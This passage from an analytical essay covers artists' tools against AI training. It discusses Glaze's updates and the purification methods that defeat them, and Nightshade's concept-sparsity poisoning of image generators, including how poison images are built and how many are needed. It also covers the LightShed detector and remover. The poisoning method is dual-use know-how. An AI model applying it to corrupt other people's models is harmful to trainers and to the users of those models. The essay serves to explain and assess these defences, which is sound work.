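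Both studies report averages, but protection varied widely between artists in the Hönig study, and an artist had no way to check her own case. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six similar protection methods, not including Glaze, on 300 artworks. The same method at the same strength protected some works well and others hardly at all, and works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. Even when they allowed an average visible change three times Glaze's standard budget, using the same setting for every work left about 18% of works below their threshold on one measure of style, including almost half of the most difficult quarter. They built a program that predicts the result before the artist posts, so it can warn her about works that no setting is likely to protect. Its scores are automatic, and both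 sides of the Glaze dispute distrust automatic scores.

### New versions and old pictures

The Glaze team kept updating the program. Version 1.0, which Thacker (2023) dates to 28 June 2023, moved the changes to parts of a picture where people notice them less. Version 2.0 was meant to be harder to defeat on several versions of Stable Diffusion, especially for smooth-surface art such as anime, according to CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0*. Hönig and colleagues had already finished their user study when version 2.0 came out, but they repeated some of the experiments with it and found that purification still worked.

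They also told the Glaze team about their results before publishing, and the team responded with version 2.1. In its update note, the Glaze Project accepts that the best purification method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It argues that the method removes an artist's own detail along with the cloak, which damages faces and heavily textured works most. Flat, smooth styles are more vulnerable, particularly those that base models can already reproduce well, such as anime and cartoons.

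IMPRESS had done badly on smooth paintings. The styles at risk therefore seem to depend on the purification method, which the artist can't know in advance.

The note calls the changes in 2.1 "short term tweaks" and shows results for three kinds of image. It says 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, which is plausible, but gives no ratings comparable to those in either user study.

Version 2.1 can't protect pictures that a trainer copied under an older cloak, so the first-mover problem remains. The Glaze Project expects artists to "re-glaze their images as needed", but a trainer's collection or an internet archive may still hold the earlier copies, and 20 of them are enough to imitate the artist's style.

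Shan compared the tools to firewalls in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, saying that people use firewalls although there are many ways around them. He also called the tools "far from future-proof" and warned artists not to trust them blindly. The comparison holds for imperfect protection in general, but unlike a firewall update, which protects the same computer from later intrusions, a Glaze update protects only new copies of a picture, not old ones.

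Hönig and colleagues warn of the same false sense of security that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had seen in Fawkes. The Glaze Project somewhat overstates this warning, taking the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none and that nobody should release such tools. The risk is real for the artists in the Glaze survey who were planning to take their pictures down, but it hardly applies to those who would have posted anyway. They gain even from a cloak that stops only careless trainers, as long as they don't mind the marks. Not every Glaze user feels safe, either. Renato Roldan, an artist who runs it on his work before uploading, told ABC News that he still hesitates to update his portfolio as often as he used to.

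Much of the testing still uses old generators. *StyleProtect* (2025) compared its method with Glaze on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is older than the version used in Glaze's original evaluation. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that newer general-purpose generators can weaken many kinds of protective perturbation, and that the more capable ones do it better. Its user study of style mimicry tested Mist, a similar tool, rather than Glaze. The current version of Glaze is 2.2. Its announcement in the Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* lists support for new graphics cards but doesn't mention stronger protection.

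## 2023 to 2026: Nightshade and the turn to deterrence

At the online town hall where Zhao offered artists his lab's help, he suggested software that would turn a picture into digital junk if someone scraped it into a dataset. The host, Karla Ortiz, more playfully proposed a tool that would make bananas come out whenever someone used her name in a prompt, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025).

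Glaze disrupts only fine-tuning, so the lab designed Nightshade to corrupt the base model itself. The lab released it in January 2024, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days.

### Concept sparsity

Earlier poisoning methods had to alter a large share of the training data, typically 5% to 20% for image classifiers. Even 1% of a dataset with 600 million pictures is six million, far more than a group of artists could supply. But Shan and colleagues realised that to corrupt what a model learns about dogs, poison images mainly have to outweigh the other pictures of dogs, not the whole dataset.

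Shan and his colleagues call this shortage of training images for any single concept "concept sparsity". To measure it, they counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, an open dataset of 600 million captioned pictures often used to train image generators. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in under 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 pictures. "Dog" appeared in 0.1% and "anime" in 0.027%.

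A model also learns about dogs from pictures of puppies, so the team made a second count that included related concepts. Anime's share of the dataset rose only slightly, to 0.036%, but neon's rose from 0.024% to 0.93%. Even by this count, more than 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.2% of the dataset.

### Moving a dog towards a cat

Shan and colleagues first tried the simplest way to poison the concept "dog", which is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This took 500 to 1,000 mislabelled pictures per concept to work well, and a person or program comparing each picture with its caption can easily spot the mismatch.

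In the Nightshade experiments, the program started with real pictures of dogs and chose those whose captions were mostly about the dog. It then asked an image generator for "a photo of a cat" and used the results as targets. Using the calculation that all three tools share, it altered each dog picture so that it was close to a generated cat in feature space. People still see a dog, and the caption still describes one, but a model that trains on the pair learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

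This takes fewer images because the poison is more consistent than ordinary training data. Ordinary pictures of dogs vary, from a sleeping puppy to a park with a dog in the distance, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. The poison images all push it towards a typical cat. Suppose each picture moves the model's concept of a dog along a line, with dogs on the positive side and cats on the negative. Four ordinary pictures might move it by 3, −1, 2 and −2, an average of 0.5. If each poison image moves it by −4, one poison image offsets eight ordinary ones.

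The team also made poison images with Glaze's method and needed about 800 per concept, roughly as many as with simple mislabelling. This supports the explanation, since Glaze also changes a picture's features but does not make many pictures push a model towards one typical example.

### Tests on four generators

Shan and colleagues trained one generator from scratch on 1 million images. They also took three existing generators, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and updated each with 100,000 new images plus the poison. (An appendix to the paper gives the size of the updates as 50,000.)

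Shan's team counted a failure whenever an automatic classifier didn't recognise the requested concept in a generated picture. Unpoisoned models failed less than 8% of the time. With 50 poison images for a concept, the failure rate was 70% to 80%, and with 200 it was above 84%. The team considers about 100 enough for a successful attack. Some pictures that the classifier accepted were still poor, such as a dog with six legs. With 50 poison images, people rated only 20% of the accepted pictures as usable.

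A Nightshade user doesn't need access to the trainer's model. When the team computed 200 poison images on one generator and used them against a different one, the second generator failed between 72% and 90% of the time. The poison also kept working after further training. A model poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after the team trained it on another 200,000 clean ones.

The poison spreads to related concepts, so replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in people's prompts wouldn't help a trainer much. With 100 poison images aimed at one concept, SDXL failed on 76% of pictures of the most closely related concepts, 22% for more distant ones, and 5% for unrelated ones, the normal rate for a clean model. Poisoning an art style also affected prompts that mentioned only an artist's name. With 200 poison images for a style such as cubism, prompts like "a painting by Picasso" failed at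 least 91% of the time. This is close to what Ortiz had asked for, except that it affects every artist known for the style.

The team then poisoned many randomly chosen concepts in SDXL at once, with 100 images for each. With 250 concepts poisoned, the model became worse at everything, including prompts nobody had targeted, and scored below a generator from 2017 on two standard measures. With 500 or more, it produced what looked like random noise.

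I would treat the last result with more caution than the others. Poisoning 250 concepts takes 25,000 images, and adding them to an update of 100,000 makes a fifth of the training data poison, as much as the older methods needed. Damaging the model trained from scratch to a similar degree took twice as many concepts, 500, which at 100 images each is one poison image for every 20 clean ones. The same ratio for LAION-Aesthetic would require about 30 million poison images.

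### How many images a real dataset would need

The results for single concepts also depend on the size of the dataset. In an update of 100,000 images, a concept that appears in 0.04% of captions has about 40 ordinary images, so 100 poison images outnumber them. In an update of 100 million, the same concept would have about 40,000 ordinary images.

Shan and colleagues added clean images to the training data of the model built from scratch. The number of poison images needed for a 90% failure rate rose in proportion, averaging 2% of the clean images related to the concept. At that rate, a concept with 240,000 clean images would require 4,800 poison images.

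This is an extrapolation from a much smaller experiment and is probably too low for many concepts, because the 2% applies to related pictures as well. Poisoning "neon" would take about 2,900 images based only on captions that contain the word, but about 112,000 with related concepts included. "Anime" has few closely related concepts and would take only about 4,300.

Users would also have to post more than this, since a trainer won't scrape every image. In the team's tests, one poison image took 94 seconds to compute on a good graphics card, so 4,800 would take about 125 hours. This is a lot for one artist but manageable for 100 artists with 48 pictures each. They would have to poison the same concept, though, and preferably move it towards the same target. If some artists turned dogs into cats and others turned them into cars, their images would lose some of the consistency the method relies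 on.

Shan and colleagues suggest that owners coordinate. In their example, Disney poisons its own pictures of Cinderella and agrees with other companies on how to poison "mermaid". A film studio has an easier task than a painter of dogs because it may supply many of the world's pictures of its own characters.

All of these tests used laboratory copies of open models, so they can't show whether Nightshade has damaged a commercial generator. Download figures can't show this either, because they don't measure how many poison images people have posted or how many of those a trainer has collected.

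### The argument for deterrence

Nightshade could be useful without ruining any generator. At its release, the team said the goal was to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", as MediaNama (2024) reported. If scraped pictures might damage a model, a trainer has to check them, risk a failed training run or pay for pictures that are safe to use, and the added expense makes a licence more attractive.

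The argument for Nightshade starts from the weakness of opt-outs. More than 10% of the 100,000 most popular websites opt out of AI crawling, according to UC San Diego, but the Nightshade team points out that owners usually can't find out who has ignored the opt-out.

Events at Cara, a social platform for artists with 1.5 million registered users, support this. Cara marks its pages with "NoAI" tags, yet Nanda (2026) reports in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* that people scraped it three times in August 2026. The first scraper, using the nickname Heft, took more than 12 million images. The second had never scraped a website before and used generative AI to do it, then published the images on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The images were still there in late August despite many requests to remove them.

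But Cara is also a difficult case for deterrence, because the scrapers were individuals collecting images for other people to train on. If those images had contained poison, it would have damaged the models other people later built with them. Heft did take his copy down, but he did so after seeing how hurt the artists were.

The second part of the argument is that a poisoned model may be expensive to repair. Methods for making a model forget particular training images don't yet work at the scale of these generators, so Shan and colleagues expect a trainer to have little choice but to return to an older version. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of graphics-card time and cost $600,000. But a trainer who keeps the previous version would lose only the latest update, which could be much cheaper. The threat is therefore more serious for a small company than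 for a large one.

Shan and colleagues also argue that Nightshade helps artists even if trainers learn to detect it. A trainer who finds a poisoned image will presumably leave it out to protect their own model, so the poison works like an opt-out for the artist.

This fits poorly with the team's own instructions. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* advises artists not to label their pictures as "Nightshaded", because trainers would filter them out and the poison would fail. An artist who only wants to keep her work out of a model should welcome the filtering. The advice makes sense if she wants to impose a cost on the trainer, which requires some poison to get through or at least be expensive to find. Nightshade can serve both aims, but easy detection makes it a weaker deterrent even as it helps keep her work out of models.

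### LightShed

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against Nightshade's poison images. Checking whether each picture matched its caption caught 47% of the poison images but also flagged 10% of clean ones. Removing the flagged images lowered the poisoned model's failure rate by less than 4%. Replacing every caption with one written by a program didn't help much, because the program still described the altered dog pictures as dogs. They acknowledged that a detector customised for Nightshade might do better.

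In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. If it performed as well outside the laboratory, it would miss about one Nightshade image in 4,800. As with the critique of Fawkes, the researchers could learn what the perturbations look like because anyone can run the program that makes them.

Part of the deterrence argument still holds despite this result. A trainer with hundreds of millions of pictures can discard a few thousand with no noticeable loss, which gives the artists the exclusion they wanted. But detecting those pictures puts little burden on the trainer. Trainers often already run an automatic check on every picture and caption, so adding another mostly takes more computing time. Even if the detector wrongly flagged one clean picture in 10,000, the trainer would lose only 60,000 from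 a collection of 600 million.

LightShed can also remove the perturbation, and Foerster and colleagues describe this as effective on Nightshade images. Removal is a bigger problem for artists, because a trainer who can clean a picture no longer has a reason to leave it out of the training data.

Removing poison without first detecting it could be expensive. At one second per picture, cleaning 600 million pictures would take about 167,000 hours of graphics-card time, slightly more than training the first Stable Diffusion took. With an accurate detector, the trainer could clean only the poison images. If these made up 1% of the collection, the job would take less than 1,700 hours and cost under $7,000 at the same hourly price. The one-second figure is an assumption, but cleaning 1% of the pictures would take a hundredth of the time whatever the true figure is.

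Pleimling and colleagues found that ordinary image generators could remove protective perturbations with only an instruction such as "Denoise the image", and that they worked better than LightShed against Mist. None of the eight case studies involved poisoning a base model, so the finding applies to Nightshade only by analogy, but it suggests that a trainer may soon not need a specialised tool.

LightShed's developers told the makers of the protective tools about the weakness and share their code only for research, so LightShed's existence doesn't mean that trainers are using it. Foerster doubts that a stronger perturbation would solve the problem. In Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, she said that her team had thought about how to design one but couldn't guarantee that nobody would break it another way. The perturbations would need to be much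 more random to escape a tool like LightShed, and that randomness could spoil the picture for people too.

### Moving first when the aim is cost

The first-mover problem still applies to each picture, but the consequences are milder than they were for Fawkes, where a failed cloak can expose a person's identity. When Nightshade stops working, the picture becomes ordinary training data, as it would have been without the poison. A removal tool developed later also would not recover the time and money a trainer had already lost to a poisoned update.

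I think the bigger difficulty is that deterrence works only if trainers believe that using the pictures will be costly. Storing pictures is cheap, so a trainer who expects a good removal tool within a year has good reason to keep scraping and train on the pictures later. Nightshade may therefore delay the use of a picture without discouraging anyone from copying it. Shan's comparison with firewalls fits this modest aim better than it fitted Glaze, because even a temporary delay that costs trainers money has some value.

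Trainers also have huge collections of images from before Nightshade existed. Dogs look the same as they did in 2022, so a generator can learn about them from old pictures. Poisoning works better on subjects a model can learn only from recent images, such as new characters, new products and artists' latest work.

### Nightshade since its release

Nightshade has changed little. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) offers version 1.0 for Windows, from January 2024, and version 1.0.2 for Mac, a bug fix from that April. Both came out more than a year before the LightShed paper.

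On the same page, the team tells artists not to post pictures altered only with Nightshade if someone might imitate their style, because Nightshade doesn't replace Glaze. Artists can apply Nightshade first and then Glaze, but using both leaves more visible marks, which are already harder to hide in pictures with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. The team said it was testing a program that combines the two, but the page doesn't list one.

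By March 2025, people had downloaded Nightshade more than 2 million times, according to Chicago magazine. Van Deun, whose email had led the lab to work on art, told the magazine that she expected Nightshade to have more impact than Glaze. Shan and colleagues were talking to several companies in creative industries that wanted to use it on their copyrighted work.

The team hopes that tools like Nightshade will push model trainers and content owners to negotiate licences. Some publishers have done so without such tools. Vox Media and The Atlantic stopped blocking AI crawlers after signing licensing deals, UC San Diego reports. Individual artists have much less bargaining power, which is a good reason for them to act together. There is no clear evidence yet that any of them has got a licensing deal because of Nightshade.

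Shan also sees a role for himself in regulation. He told Chicago magazine that regulators want honest advice about generative AI from people independent of companies like Google, Meta and Microsoft, and that very few technologists can offer it. Asked whether opposing those companies might harm his career, he said his personal risk mattered less than what was at stake.
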